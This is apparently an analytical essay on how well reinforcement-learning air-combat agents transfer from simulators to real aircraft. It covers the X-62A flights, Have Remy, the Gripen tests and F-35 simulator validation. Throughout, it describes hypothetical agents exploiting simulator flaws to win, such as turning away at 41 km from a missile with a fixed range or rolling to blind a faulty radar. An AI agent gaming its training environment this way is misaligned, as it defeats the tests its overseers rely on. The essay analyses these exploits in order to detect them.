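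$$h_I(x) = \min\left\{\, h_b\bigl(\varphi_b(T,x)\bigr),\; \min_{0\le t\le T} h\bigl(\varphi_b(t,x)\bigr) \right\}$$

Here $\varphi_b(t,x)$ is the predicted state after $t$ seconds of the backup manoeuvre. The inner minimum is the narrowest safety margin at any point in the next $T$ seconds. The term with $h_b$ checks that the manoeuvre ends in a condition that the aircraft can safely maintain. The system then mixes the two sets of commands:

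$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max\{0,\,h_I(x)\}}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how early the system steps in.

Suppose that the backup is a pull-up that reduces the rate of descent by 32 feet per second every second, and that $\beta$ is 0.002 per foot. For an aircraft in level flight 3,000 feet above the floor, $\lambda$ is about 0.2%, so the pilot notices nothing. If the aircraft is diving at 320 feet per second, the pull-up would use 1,600 feet, the margin is only 1,400, and $\lambda$ rises to 6%. If it is still diving at that rate 1,800 feet above the floor, $\lambda$ is 67%, and at 1,600 feet the backup has full control. (In the actual tests, the backup was a level turn through 180 degrees, which also keeps an aircraft out of forbidden airspace.)

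Singletary and colleagues prove that an aircraft starting within the safe region will stay there if it behaves as their equations predict. Between 9 and 20 September 2024, they tested limits on g, altitude and position, alone and in combination, at 14 test points over five flights. A human pilot flew every test point and deliberately tried to break the limits. The researchers count all 14 as successes.

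The filter has a fidelity gap of its own, however. Its equations treat the aircraft as a point with no wind acting on it, and they assume that the g-load $N$ follows the commanded load $u$ with a simple lag:

$$\dot N = \frac{u - N}{\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the time constant of the lag. In this model the load can never overshoot the command, so capping commands at 4 g should keep the aircraft at or below 4 g. On the real aircraft, the load went over the limit by a fraction of a g, because the real controls respond in a more complicated way. That was harmless with a limit as low as 4 g. If the limit were the load at which the wings suffer damage, the system would need a margin, which Singletary and colleagues suggest as one remedy.

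The filter's equations also leave out changes in airspeed, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as the balance between pilot and backup shifted. The researchers could have reduced the bobbing by giving the backup more authority, but they wanted the pilot to keep some control.

A pilot trying to break the limits is a demanding test, probably more so than an agent trained to respect them. But a learned agent might find sequences of commands that no pilot would try. An agent trained with the filter on could also come to rely on it. The filter did not prevent collisions with other aircraft, the main danger in a dogfight, and the researchers leave that problem to future work. It also limits only where and how the aircraft flies, so an agent could fully exploit a faulty gun model without coming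 near an altitude limit.

### Simulated weapons on a real aircraft

In the live dogfights, as in the simulator, a computer calculated which shots would have hit. Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that built the AlphaDogfight simulator, also developed the simulated weapons for the live flights and the software that connected the agents to the aircraft.

Write $J(A,W)$ for an agent's win rate with aircraft $A$ and weapons $W$, each either simulated or real. The simulator's total error is then the sum of two parts:

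$$J(A_{\text{sim}},W_{\text{sim}}) - J(A_{\text{real}},W_{\text{real}}) = \underbrace{J(A_{\text{sim}},W_{\text{sim}}) - J(A_{\text{real}},W_{\text{sim}})}_{\text{aircraft error}} + \underbrace{J(A_{\text{real}},W_{\text{sim}}) - J(A_{\text{real}},W_{\text{real}})}_{\text{weapon error}}$$

A live test with simulated weapons can measure the aircraft error but not the weapon error. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its fights in the simulator and 85% in live tests, but would win only 55% with real guns. The live tests would reveal the 5-point loss, which looks like excellent transfer, but not the further 30-point loss with real guns.

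The X-62A flights are still good evidence about whether the agents exploited errors in the flight model. An agent whose tactics depended on turns that a real F-16 can't make would have had trouble flying them, and Valpiani said that the agents "performed well in general". That makes a gross exploit of the flight model unlikely, at least in the manoeuvres that the crews tried. The safety record shows only that the aircraft stayed within its limits, which it could have done whether the agents were using sound tactics or exploiting the gun model.

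The dogfights also can't settle the argument about the head-on gun attacks of 2020. Under that contest's damage formula, an attacker that breaks off at 2,000 feet does 16% of the damage of one that keeps firing down to 500 feet, whatever the closing speed. One that stopped at the 1,000-foot safety limit would do 64%. Air Force training rules also ban head-on gun attacks, so agents that obeyed those rules would not have taken the shot. The nose-to-nose passes probably tested collision avoidance better than gunnery.

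In flight, as in simulation, the agent was also given its opponent's position. The Air Force test pilot Search (2025) explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the agent received the other aircraft's data directly and didn't have to find the aircraft with sensors. This data might amount to fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors could produce megabits every second. Search adds that the X-62A flights involved no uncooperative adversaries.

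Engineers could easily investigate part of the weapon error by rescoring the recorded flight paths with a more detailed gun model, because shells don't change how either aircraft flies until they hit. If the new scoring removed most of an agent's kills but not the human pilot's, that would be strong evidence that the agent's tactics relied on the simpler model. No such comparison is public. The approach works less well for missiles, because the target manoeuvres in response to the missile, so a different missile would change the flight paths.

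### Have Remy and the missile that wasn't there

In the Have Remy project, Test Pilot School students worked with Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works on missile evasion throughout 2025. Aerospace America gives the fullest account. Lockheed Martin produced dozens of agents and trained them in simplified scenarios with domain randomisation. The best agents moved on to more detailed simulators, and at least five flew the X-62A during about half a dozen flights in autumn 2025.

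On each flight the crew took off manually, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. The agent then reacted to a missile that existed only in software. A run ended when the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points flown after billions of simulated missions.

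Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) describes the evasion as successful. But participants told Aerospace America that they judged the project by whether the agents behaved in flight as they had in simulation, and agreed that they did. They didn't judge it by evasion because some scenarios were impossible to survive. Their criterion is reasonable for a flight test, but it only measures error in the aircraft model, because the missile was simulated in both settings. If the missile model turned too slowly, the agents would dodge it both in the simulator and in flight over California.

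Lockheed Martin's engineers also recreated behaviour seen in flight in the simulator, a process the company calls "real-to-sim transfer". They used the recreation to find faults and test changes, and sent updated agents to the aircraft within hours. Separate monitoring software assessed how closely the agents reproduced their simulated performance in flight, but the company has published no figures for how well the two matched. The Aviationist notes that the announcement does not make clear whether the team repeated this cycle of flight, simulation and updates or completed it only once.

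This kind of feedback makes the simulated aircraft more accurate, much as flight recordings did for racing drones. It can't improve the missile model, since no real missile flew. Once the simulated F-16 no longer turns too well, further training may lead an agent to rely on errors in the missile model instead, because those may offer the easiest remaining gains.

Such an agent is hard to judge from the cockpit, as one manoeuvre showed. Most of the evasions were familiar to the pilots, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving. But in one run, the agent banked right and pushed the nose away to go left, instead of banking left and pulling. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer on board, recalled floating out of the seat as the turn became a dive, and called the flight "extremely nauseating".

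The real aircraft flew this turn, so the turn did not depend on impossible aerodynamics. It may be a good tactic that pilots avoid because it is so unpleasant, and discomfort wouldn't matter in an uncrewed aircraft. But if the simulated missile predicted the target's path from its bank angle, assuming that aircraft turn in the direction they bank, then banking right to go left would make the prediction wrong every time. A real missile that tracked only the target's motion would be unaffected. Nothing suggests that Lockheed Martin's simulated missile predicted paths this way. Engineers could check for such a flaw by running the same agent against several missile models with different guidance and comparing the strange turn with an ordinary one. The published accounts don't cover whether they did this, or how widely they varied the missile during training.

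### Live sensors and ordinary F-16s

In April 2026 the Test Pilot School replaced another simulated part with a real one. In the HAVE HEAT project, the X-62A carried an infrared sensor pod that tracked a live T-38 jet, and an agent used the data to fly to a position from which it could engage. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. D'Urso's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) notes that the public first heard of them on 4 August.

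This was an advance on the 2023 dogfights, because an agent that relied on perfect knowledge of its target would have struggled with a sensor that can lose track of that target. But Lockheed Martin doesn't say how many attempts failed, whether the T-38 tried to escape, or how the intercepts compared with those in simulation. Flying to a good position is also easier than keeping a gun aimed at a turning opponent.

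A parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put another developer's agent on the aircraft and tested improved rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits their users set. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* gives no results for those rules but reports that the aircraft will next receive a radar.

Agents have also begun to fly standard F-16s. Under a programme called VENOM, the Air Force and DARPA fitted several of these jets with a kit that lets a pilot switch between human and AI control. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, reports that pilots began checking the modified aircraft in June 2026 and that an agent took control in flight about a month later, with a pilot monitoring from the cockpit. A small fleet could produce far more flight data than a single X-62A, and from aircraft closer to those in service.

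DARPA (2026) plans to use the VENOM jets to test teams of agents in fights beyond visual range. Valpiani, by then a DARPA programme manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI in such fights. At those distances the outcome depends mostly on missiles, which the tests will almost certainly still simulate.

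## Long-range air combat, from research simulators to the Gripen E

In combat beyond visual range, an aircraft's ability to turn tightly matters less than the range of its radar and missiles. A simulator's largest errors are therefore likely to be in how it models radar, missiles, electronic warfare (jamming or deceiving an enemy's sensors and radios) and enemy pilots. These are harder to measure than the flight of one's own aircraft, and the data is often secret.

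*BVR Gym* (Scukins, Klein and colleagues, 2024) presents an open simulator of long-range air combat from the Swedish aircraft maker Saab and the university KTH. It pairs JSBSim's F-16 with a missile of the team's own design. Real missile performance is highly classified, so the team used public estimates, citing Wikipedia's article on the American AIM-120. The agent receives the enemy aircraft's position without any interference. The enemy follows a short set of hand-written rules, because real long-range fights are rare and have left few records to learn from.

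The agent first learned to escape a missile when it knew where the enemy had launched the missile but not where the missile was now. Its reward was the distance by which the missile missed. The agent learned to dive into denser air, which slows the missile, and to fly away from the launch point, as pilots practise in training. It later won more one-against-one fights than it lost. But those fights always started from the same positions, so the agent may have learned one good sequence of moves against one predictable enemy.

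The Brazilian experiment carries a similar risk of overfitting because it uses level fights and opponents that don't adapt, and Dantas and colleagues did not check the agents' behaviour against real flight data. The missile model probably had little influence on what these agents learned, because the reward concerned angles and speeds, and scripted rules still handled reactions to threats. In preliminary tests, agents rewarded individually, for instance for getting close to an opponent, pursued conflicting goals and left their formation uncovered, a reward problem that a better missile model would not have fixed.

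### One policy in five aircraft

BVR Sim is a Chinese simulator by Sun and Tan, one at a university in Beijing and the other at the Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an. They write that its radar and missile parameters are simplified and that its modelling of electronic warfare, communications, weather, countermeasures and terrain that hides aircraft from radar is incomplete. By default, the simulator selects the target and the weapon, so the policy decides only where to fly, how fast, and when to fire.

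A low-level controller turns those decisions into movements of the control surfaces and throttle, and each type of aircraft needs its own controller settings. Sun and Tan trained a policy only on the F-16, then had it fly five types of aircraft against a fixed, rule-based opponent, with 960 fights for each combination. They ran every test twice, once with the aircraft's own settings and once with the F-16's.

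| Aircraft | Wins with its own controller settings | Wins with the F-16's settings |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 (used in training) | 52.8% | 53.1% |
| F-15 | 47.4% | 24.9% |
| F/A-18 | 22.0% | 1.9% |
| F-22 | 80.1% | 0.0% |
| F-4N | 32.5% | 26.0% |
| Average of the four new aircraft | 45.5% | 13.2% |

The policy won more often in the F-22 than in the aircraft it had trained on when the settings were right, but it never won in the F-22 when they were wrong, even though its tactics, the enemy and the missiles were the same. Across the four new aircraft it did worse than a scripted pilot, which averaged 17%. This was an ordinary loss of performance, since the policy had trained with correct settings and had no opportunity to exploit the wrong ones.

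Training on all five aircraft raised the average win rate across them from 47% to 55% when the controller settings were correct. But when the controller used the F-16's settings, the policy trained on all five still won less than 1% of its fights in the F/A-18 and the F-22.

Only the aggregate results of this experiment survive, so no one can check how much they depended on a lucky training run. The test shows that a tactical policy can move between simulated aircraft, which is useful. But every fight took place in the same simulator, with the same simplified radar and missiles, so the results can't show whether the tactics would work against a real missile.

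### A missile that always stops at 40 kilometres

An agent could learn to exploit a flaw in how a simulator models missiles. Suppose the simulator removes every missile after 40 kilometres of flight. The enemy fires when the agent is 50 kilometres away, which is reasonable because an aircraft that keeps coming will meet the missile on the way. The agent learns to turn away 41 kilometres from the launch point, so the missile vanishes before reaching it. The agent repeats this until the enemy has no missiles left, then attacks without risk.

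A real missile has no such fixed limit. After its motor burns out, it slows down because of drag, which BVR Sim calculates as

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho V^2 C S$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $V$ is the missile's speed, $C$ is its drag coefficient and $S$ is its reference area. If the missile has mass $m$ and flies level, and $C$ stays constant, the distance it covers while slowing from $V_0$ to $V_1$ is

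$$x = \frac{2m}{\rho C S}\,\ln\frac{V_0}{V_1}$$

and the time this takes is

$$T = \frac{2m}{\rho C S}\left(\frac{1}{V_1}-\frac{1}{V_0}\right)$$

Halving the density of the air therefore doubles how far the missile flies. The greatest distance from which the missile can hit a target is $x + vT$ if the target flies towards the launch point at speed $v$, and $x - vT$ if it flees at the same speed.

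In this example, the missile starts to coast at 1,200 metres per second and is useless below 400. At an altitude of 10 kilometres, it covers 60 kilometres before slowing to that speed. The air at 5 kilometres is about 1.8 times as dense as at 10. The distances below are for a target flying at 300 metres per second at the missile's altitude, and they exclude the effects of the climb and the time the motor burns.

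| Altitude | Distance the missile flies | Greatest launch distance if the target keeps coming | Greatest launch distance if the target flees at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 60 km | 87 km | 33 km |
| 5 km | 34 km | 49 km | 18 km |

At an altitude of 5 kilometres, the agent's tactic works, because the real missile gives out even sooner than the simulated one. At 10 kilometres, the agent still turns away 41 kilometres from the enemy's launch point, but the missile keeps gaining on it and hits after about 85 seconds, some 57 kilometres from that point. Anyone who tested the tactic only at low altitude would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

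Rerunning the same policy with the drag equation instead of the fixed limit would expose the exploit. The policy would lose most of its wins at high altitude. An agent that fled as soon as the enemy fired would still escape, because it would be 50 kilometres away, well beyond the 33 kilometres within which the missile could catch it.

BVR Sim and BVR Gym both model thinner air at altitude, so this crude version of the trick would not work in either. But a correct equation with a wrong number in it can have the same effect. If the simulated drag coefficient is 20% too high, the missile flies 50 kilometres at high altitude instead of 60, and falls nearly 5 kilometres short of the fleeing agent. Training would again teach the agent that turning away at 41 kilometres is safe. The drag coefficients of an enemy's missiles are among the things an air force is least likely to know accurately.

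### Fast simulators and accurate ones

Planners looking for the best way to use a whole force rely on the same missile ranges. The research organisation RAND published an early study of this kind in 2020, *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* by Zhang, Xu and colleagues. According to a summary on the bookseller Menrva Books' site, the study's prototype connects open-source learning software to AFSIM, a standard Defense Department combat simulator, to develop and evaluate new ways of fighting in the air.

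Zhang and colleagues warned that reward functions can change an AI's behaviour drastically and unexpectedly, so designers must take care to capture risk and intent. They also recommended tuning simulations to balance speed against accuracy, meaning how well the results transfer to the real world. The missile example shows why this balance is hard to achieve. A fixed range is quicker to compute than a flight path and may be accurate enough for many fights, but a learning agent will search for the fights where it is too inaccurate.

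AI planning tools have improved since then. Breaking Defense reported in January 2026 that the best of several tools in an Air Force experiment produced courses of action for a complex scenario faster than military professionals and with fewer errors. Such a plan can still use a wrong missile range if the planners and the tool both take that range from the same source.

Training an agent in several simulators in turn is one way to avoid choosing between speed and accuracy. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (Strand, Gorton and colleagues, 2023) describes a system from Norway's defence research establishment that lets an agent learn basic skills in a fast simulator, then move to a slower, more detailed one. The system uses a standard connection that many military simulators share. An agent could also train across several simulators, as in DARPA's TIAMAT programme.

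LEAD's fast simulator ignores gravity and air pressure, and only limits how sharply an aircraft can accelerate and turn. Thin air would not extend a missile's range in it, so an agent that trained only there could easily learn something like the 41-kilometre trick. Training in a more detailed simulator would then have to correct the habit.

In their one experiment, Strand and colleagues trained a wingman to hold formation beside an aircraft flying straight and level. After about 1,290 simulated hours, which took just over four hours to run, the wingman came within 250 metres of its assigned place in 84% of 9,000 tests. About half of the training runs produced an agent that seemed to have learned nothing. The researchers used a second simulator only to display the results, and left training across simulators to future work.

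The Norwegian system is meant to produce better opponents for pilots in simulator training. Existing computer-controlled opponents are so predictable that pilots are tempted to exploit their weaknesses instead of practising what the exercise is supposed to teach. Pilot training, like reinforcement learning, can therefore reward beating the simulator.

### Models that estimate their own uncertainty

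In November 2022, DARPA asked for proposals for its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, seeking both better simulation and better agents for live missions with several aircraft, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI reinforcements to bolster US air combat capability* (2022). DARPA wants the simulation models to be fast and accurate, to capture uncertainty, and to improve automatically with more data.

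Design Development Today's *BAE Systems Lands $4M DARPA Contract for Tactical Autonomy Program* describes BAE's work on learned models of existing sensors, electronic warfare systems and weapons. Morris reports in *DARPA, Lockheed Team Up for AI-Enabled Weapons Drones* that Lockheed Martin received $4.6 million for similar work over 18 months. Lockheed is building surrogate models, which are quick approximations that engineers fit to the results of something slower or more expensive.

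A common way to make such a model estimate its own uncertainty is to train several networks on the same data. They tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce, so the spread of their predictions is a rough warning. Training can then mark down tactics that the model is unsure about, for example by scoring each policy $\pi$ as

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \mu(\pi) - \lambda\,\sigma(\pi)$$

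where $\mu$ is the average predicted win rate, $\sigma$ is the spread of the predictions, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious to be. Suppose that one tactic has a predicted win rate of 90% with a spread of 20 points, and another has 75% with a spread of 3. With $\lambda$ at 1, the second tactic wins, by 72 to 70. An ordinary simulator would have picked the first.

This could discourage many exploits, because agents often find them in unusual situations with little data. But it doesn't help when all the networks make the same error. If engineers fit them to a detailed simulator with the wrong drag coefficient, the networks will all predict nearly the same wrong missile range. The spread of their predictions measures uncertainty about what the detailed simulator would calculate, not about what the real missile would do. To cover uncertainty about the real missile, engineers have to randomise the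 drag coefficient.

### AIR in 2026

AIR's agents first flew in July 2026, in the first AI-controlled flight of a VENOM F-16. Aerospace America reports that DARPA has invested more than $132 million in AIR and that the agency declined to say which contractors developed the agents. Future flights will begin with dogfights, move on to one-against-one fights at growing distances, and then add wingmen until there are four aircraft on each side. At some point the agents will also face electronic warfare.

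Valpiani, then AIR's manager, told the magazine that the new agents must use the same sensors as human pilots, instead of the "perfect" information that agents received on the X-62A. The X-62A's infrared intercepts of a T-38 were a partial exception. Using real sensors removes one large source of error from the tests.

The missiles will still be simulated. Valpiani said that the agents would use "exactly the same weapons flyout models" as the operational fleet. These models predict where a missile would go. Using them is better than having each developer invent one, and it makes the agents' results comparable with those of human pilots. But as in the Have Remy flights, an agent that exploits an error in the missile model would also do so in the air.

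Morris said AIR was planned to last four years, which would have ended in November 2026 if counted from its launch. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* still described combat beyond visual range as the next step. DARPA (2026) says that AIR will keep improving how quickly and how well its models predict, and will expand the flight tests to several aircraft at once.

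Li and Castor (2026), in *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics*, trained models to predict the winner of simulated fights between two pairs of AIR agents, using 53 measurements such as distance, altitude, speed and remaining missiles. One model predicted the winner with 87.8% accuracy after a minute of the fight. This result is less impressive if the fights were one-sided, since if one side won 80% of them, always picking that side would be 80% accurate.

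Such a predictor could help find exploits. If it gives one side a near-certain chance of winning when an experienced pilot sees an even fight, the agent may have found a new tactic or a flaw in the simulator. The predictor alone can't distinguish between the two, because it learned from the same simulator as the agents. Li and Castor were interested in new tactics and in errors by the agents, but these fights would also be good ones to rerun with a different missile model.

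### Centaur against a real Gripen

Sweden flew an agent in long-range combat against a real aircraft a year before AIR's first flight. Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, flew on a Saab Gripen E fighter between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Saab (2025) announced three flights in which Centaur had control of the aircraft, carried out manoeuvres and signalled to the pilot when to fire. Sweden's defence procurement agency paid for the project.

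In the third flight, the opponent was a Gripen D with a human crew. According to TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025), the Gripen E's own sensors supplied data on the target, and an airborne early-warning aircraft gave both sides additional data. The testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and in some runs they switched off the data from command and control. The weapons were simulated. Nordic Defence Sector's *Saab och Helsing genomför testflygning med AI* reports that a safety pilot was ready to take over.

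Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with 'Centaur'* says the first two flights took place "via a simulator", while Saab counts all three as flights of the Gripen E. Both accounts could be true if the real aircraft first flew against simulated opponents, as the X-62A did, but neither says so.

The third flight was a better test of long-range combat than the X-62A's dogfights in one important respect, because Centaur had to work with real radar data on a real aircraft, including any gaps and delays. Switching off the command data was also a sensible way to check whether Centaur relied on a complete picture. However, a friendly Gripen is an easier target than an enemy that jams the radar, and the published accounts mention no jamming.

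The agent's advice on when to fire is harder to judge. A good firing cue depends on how far the missile can fly and what the target will do next, the same quantities as in the missile example. Because the aircraft fired no missiles, the flight could show that Centaur gave its cues when it was trained to, but not that the missiles would have hit.

Saab and Helsing disclosed little about how well the agent's training in simulation transferred to flight. GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing's AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet* reports that Helsing described its training method as large-scale reinforcement learning. Helsing's Antoine Bordes told reporters that the agent had accumulated about 50 years of pilot experience in a few hours, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets*. Preparations had begun six months before, initially with data from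 Gripen simulations. Marcus Wandt, Saab's chief innovation officer and a test pilot, said it was no longer "a given" that a human pilot would beat an AI-supported opponent. None of these accounts includes a win rate or compares the agent's results in flight with those in simulation.

### From 1,200 simulated hours to a billion

In November 2026 Saab revealed that it had also been flying its own agents on the Gripen E. *Saab unveils its AIFPA, working with its own AI agents* (Felstead, 2026) dates these flights from 2025, while AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) says they have gone on for around two years, which would mean they began before Centaur's. AIN also reports that Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, considers the agents ready for operational use, and that the only thing delaying them is the Swedish customer's ability to absorb them.

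Saab now trains its agents on a Swedish supercomputer with 1,152 Nvidia graphics processors. Nilsson said that an hour of computing used to produce 1,200 hours of simulated flight and can now produce a billion. At that rate, each processor would simulate about 870,000 hours of flight per hour, more than 8,000 times the speed of BVR Sim on a desktop computer. The figure is possible, because graphics processors can run thousands of simple simulations at once, but it is hard to reconcile with the "high-fidelity" simulations that Saab says it uses. Either much of the training uses simpler simulations, or the billion is a theoretical maximum.

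More simulated flying also gives an agent more opportunities to find a rare bug, so a simulator that is good enough for 1,200 hours of training may not be good enough for a billion. If one tactic in a million triggers the bug and the agent tries one new tactic at random each simulated hour, the chance of finding it rises from about 0.1% in 1,200 hours to practically 100% in a billion.

Saab tests the agents in demanding and degraded conditions and builds up evidence before they fly. These tests should catch an agent that depends on perfect sensors or a working datalink. They would catch one that depends on an incorrect missile range only if they also vary how far the missile can fly.

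## Validating the F-35's Joint Simulation Environment

Checking a combat simulator well enough to trust its results can take years, and checking the F-35 stealth fighter's Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) took eight. At the JSE, in Naval Air Station Patuxent River, Maryland, human pilots sit in cockpits and fly simulated F-35s against simulated aircraft, missiles and air defences. The simulated F-35s run the real aircraft's mission software. The Pentagon had to complete 64 test missions in the JSE before deciding on full-rate production.

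### What test ranges could not reproduce

In operational testing, military crews fly a new aircraft on realistic missions. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approves the test plans and judges the results. For the F-35, realistic missions had to include the modern aircraft and air defences of a major military power in realistic numbers, and no test range could provide that.

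Test ranges imitate modern air-defence radars with emulators, which transmit similar signals. The F-35 programme had 16 emulators and moved 13 of them from Nevada for four electronic-attack missions off California. Crews flew the missions 11 months after the move began. DOT&E concluded in its fiscal year 2020 report that the simulator was the only place outside a war where anyone could evaluate the F-35 adequately.

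The test plan therefore split the missions between real aircraft and the simulator. The 64 simulated missions made up 42% of the total, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a chapter of its fiscal year 2022 report. That implies about 150 missions in all. In 11 of the 64, pilots defended airspace against enemy aircraft, and in 22 they defended against cruise missiles. In the other 31, they attacked enemy aircraft, air defences and other ground targets.

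### Eight years to 64 missions

Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, was originally going to supply the simulator, then called the Verification Simulation. By late 2015 the programme had flight data for fewer than 10% of the planned comparisons between simulator and aircraft, and most of those comparisons showed significant differences. The company's price for finishing the work had also risen sharply. In September 2015 the F-35 programme office assigned a government team, led by the Navy's aviation command, to build the JSE instead. Lockheed Martin still had to provide its digital model of the aircraft, "F-35 In-A-Box".

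The programme office expected the JSE to be ready in 2017. The date slipped by nearly a year every year for the next six years, as DOT&E reported for fiscal year 2021, because the office had underestimated the work of connecting so many models and validating the result. Lieutenant General Eric Fick, then head of the F-35 programme, told Congress that putting the F-35, other aircraft, ground threats and all their weapons into one simulation was "a very daunting problem", according to Defense Daily.

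In August 2020 the programme office decided that the simulator did not fully represent the F-35 and that testers could not use it until engineers fixed it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported this in *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2021). Several models were still interacting wrongly that year, and pandemic travel limits kept the separate teams from solving the problems together. In May 2021 three research institutions, including the Johns Hopkins laboratory that built the AlphaDogfight simulator, concluded that the project needed more people and money.

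By October 2022 the team had only two faults left to fix before the trials. DOT&E expected further checks to reveal more, and they did. A committee of F-35 officials approved the simulator on 1 September 2023, and pilots finished the 64 missions on 21 September, according to Military Times' *F-35 program finishes years-late tests needed for full production* (2023). DOT&E published its evaluation in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March.

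Production went ahead before the simulator was ready. GAO warned in *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2022) that the Pentagon was on course to buy about a third of its planned F-35s before the decision, and that fixing finished aircraft costs more than fixing a design. By May 2024 the programme had delivered more than 990 aircraft across all customers, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024). With so many aircraft already built, the programme had a strong interest in seeing the simulator approved, which is a good reason to have a separate office judge whether the testing is adequate.

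### Comparing the simulator with the aircraft

The process that took so long is called verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that the simulator meets its specifications, validation checks that it matches reality well enough for a stated use, and accreditation is the official approval for that use.

The process starts with the intended use, because that determines which errors matter. Trained pilots would fly 64 missions in simulated F-35s with one version of the software, to show how well the aircraft fights and survives. An error in how far away an enemy radar can detect the F-35 could decide the outcome of a mission, while an error in how the aircraft handles on landing would hardly affect the results.

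Engineers next check the simulator's components one at a time and document the evidence for each. In October 2022, officials rated 74% of the evidence packages as likely to be approved, with the rest still in progress. For the F-35's own systems, the evidence comes largely from flight tests. GTRI, a research institute at Georgia Tech, developed tools for comparing flight data with the simulator's less noisy results.

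The F-35's real detection ranges are secret, but invented numbers show how such a comparison works. Suppose that in 16 real passes, the radar first detects a certain target at an average of 100 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 10 kilometres, and that the simulator's average is 104. A difference of 4 kilometres could easily be chance, so an ordinary significance test would find nothing wrong. But failing to find an error does not show that the simulator is accurate. If the planned missions can tolerate an error of $\delta$, engineers should require

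$$\left|\bar x_{\text{sim}} - \bar x_{\text{real}}\right| + 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \le \delta$$

where $\bar x_{\text{sim}}$ and $\bar x_{\text{real}}$ are the two averages, $n$ is the number of real passes and $s$ is their standard deviation. (Engineers can run the simulator often enough to make chance negligible on that side.) In this example the left-hand side is 4 + 4.9, or 8.9 kilometres. If the missions can tolerate only 5, then 16 passes are far too few. With the same averages and the same spread, it would take about 385 passes to show that the simulator is good enough.

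Setting the tolerance requires a judgement about tactics. If pilots never fire from beyond 60 kilometres, it makes little difference if they detect a target at 104 kilometres in the simulator but at 100 in the real aircraft. But if the enemy can fire from 102, pilots in the real aircraft would not detect the threat until it was already within firing range, while those in the simulator would detect it just before. GTRI accordingly describes the analysis as a comparison of data together with "operational relevance". In his testimony, Fick set a stricter standard, to "exactly duplicate" what happens in the open air, which no simulator could meet and accreditation does not require.

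A simulation can be inaccurate even when each of its component models is accurate. The F-35 combines data from several sensors into one picture for the pilot. If the simulated radar and infrared sensor are each accurate but one delivers its data half a second late, the pilot may see one enemy as two. The last stage of validation therefore tests the models together.

Flight data can validate only part of the simulation. DOT&E warned repeatedly that without data from open-air tests, the JSE might misrepresent the F-35 and mislead commanders and Congress. Those tests can show how the F-35's sensors respond to an emulated radar, but the models of enemy missiles probably depend heavily on intelligence and engineering judgement.

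### Approved for one test, with 65 known faults

The 2023 accreditation covered the F-35's initial operational test and came "with limitations". DOT&E counted 65 remaining deficiencies in the F-35 model, the simulated battlespace, and the models of enemy and friendly forces. It examined the workarounds and decided that the testing would be adequate. That decision is defensible, because a simulator with known faults can still give valid results in tests that the faults don't affect. But the public report doesn't list the faults, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

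New F-35 software requires a new accreditation. Engineers began installing the model of the next version in August 2024. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, from its fiscal year 2025 report, gives the target for approval as early fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. A single update therefore takes more than two years, even if it stays on schedule.

The Air Force planned to open a second JSE site at Nellis in Nevada by the end of 2025, with up to 12 F-35 cockpits and four for the F-22. Trey Rawls, who commanded AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test centre, said the JSE could support testing and training for all future acquisition programmes. That would include uncrewed aircraft, although the expansion DOT&E describes is for piloted fighters.

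### Why the approval does not cover training an agent

Validation checks the simulator under a sample of conditions that planners choose and pilots are likely to reach. Because pilots follow established tactics, this sample can cover most of what happens in a test with human crews. A learning agent need not follow those tactics, so training can lead it to conditions that nobody checked.

Suppose a fault in a simulated missile affects one human-flown mission in 1,000. It would have about a 6% chance of appearing in 64 missions. Even if it turned every affected mission from a defeat into a victory, it would raise the pilots' expected win rate by only 0.1 percentage points, so the simulator would still be fit for the test. An AI agent that initially met the fault at the same rate would meet it about 1,000 times in a million training missions, which would give it many chances to learn to exploit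 it.

If all 64 missions showed no sign of a fault, testers could be 95% confident that no single fault affects more than about 4.6% of such missions, but they could not rule out rarer faults.

Workarounds for known faults would fail too. If a simulated air-defence radar lost track of any aircraft that rolled upside down 40 kilometres away, test directors could ask pilots not to do that, and analysts could discard any mission in which it happened. But an agent rewarded for survival would learn to do it every time. Its developers could penalise the roll, but they would need a similar rule for every known fault that an agent could exploit, and the unknown faults would remain.

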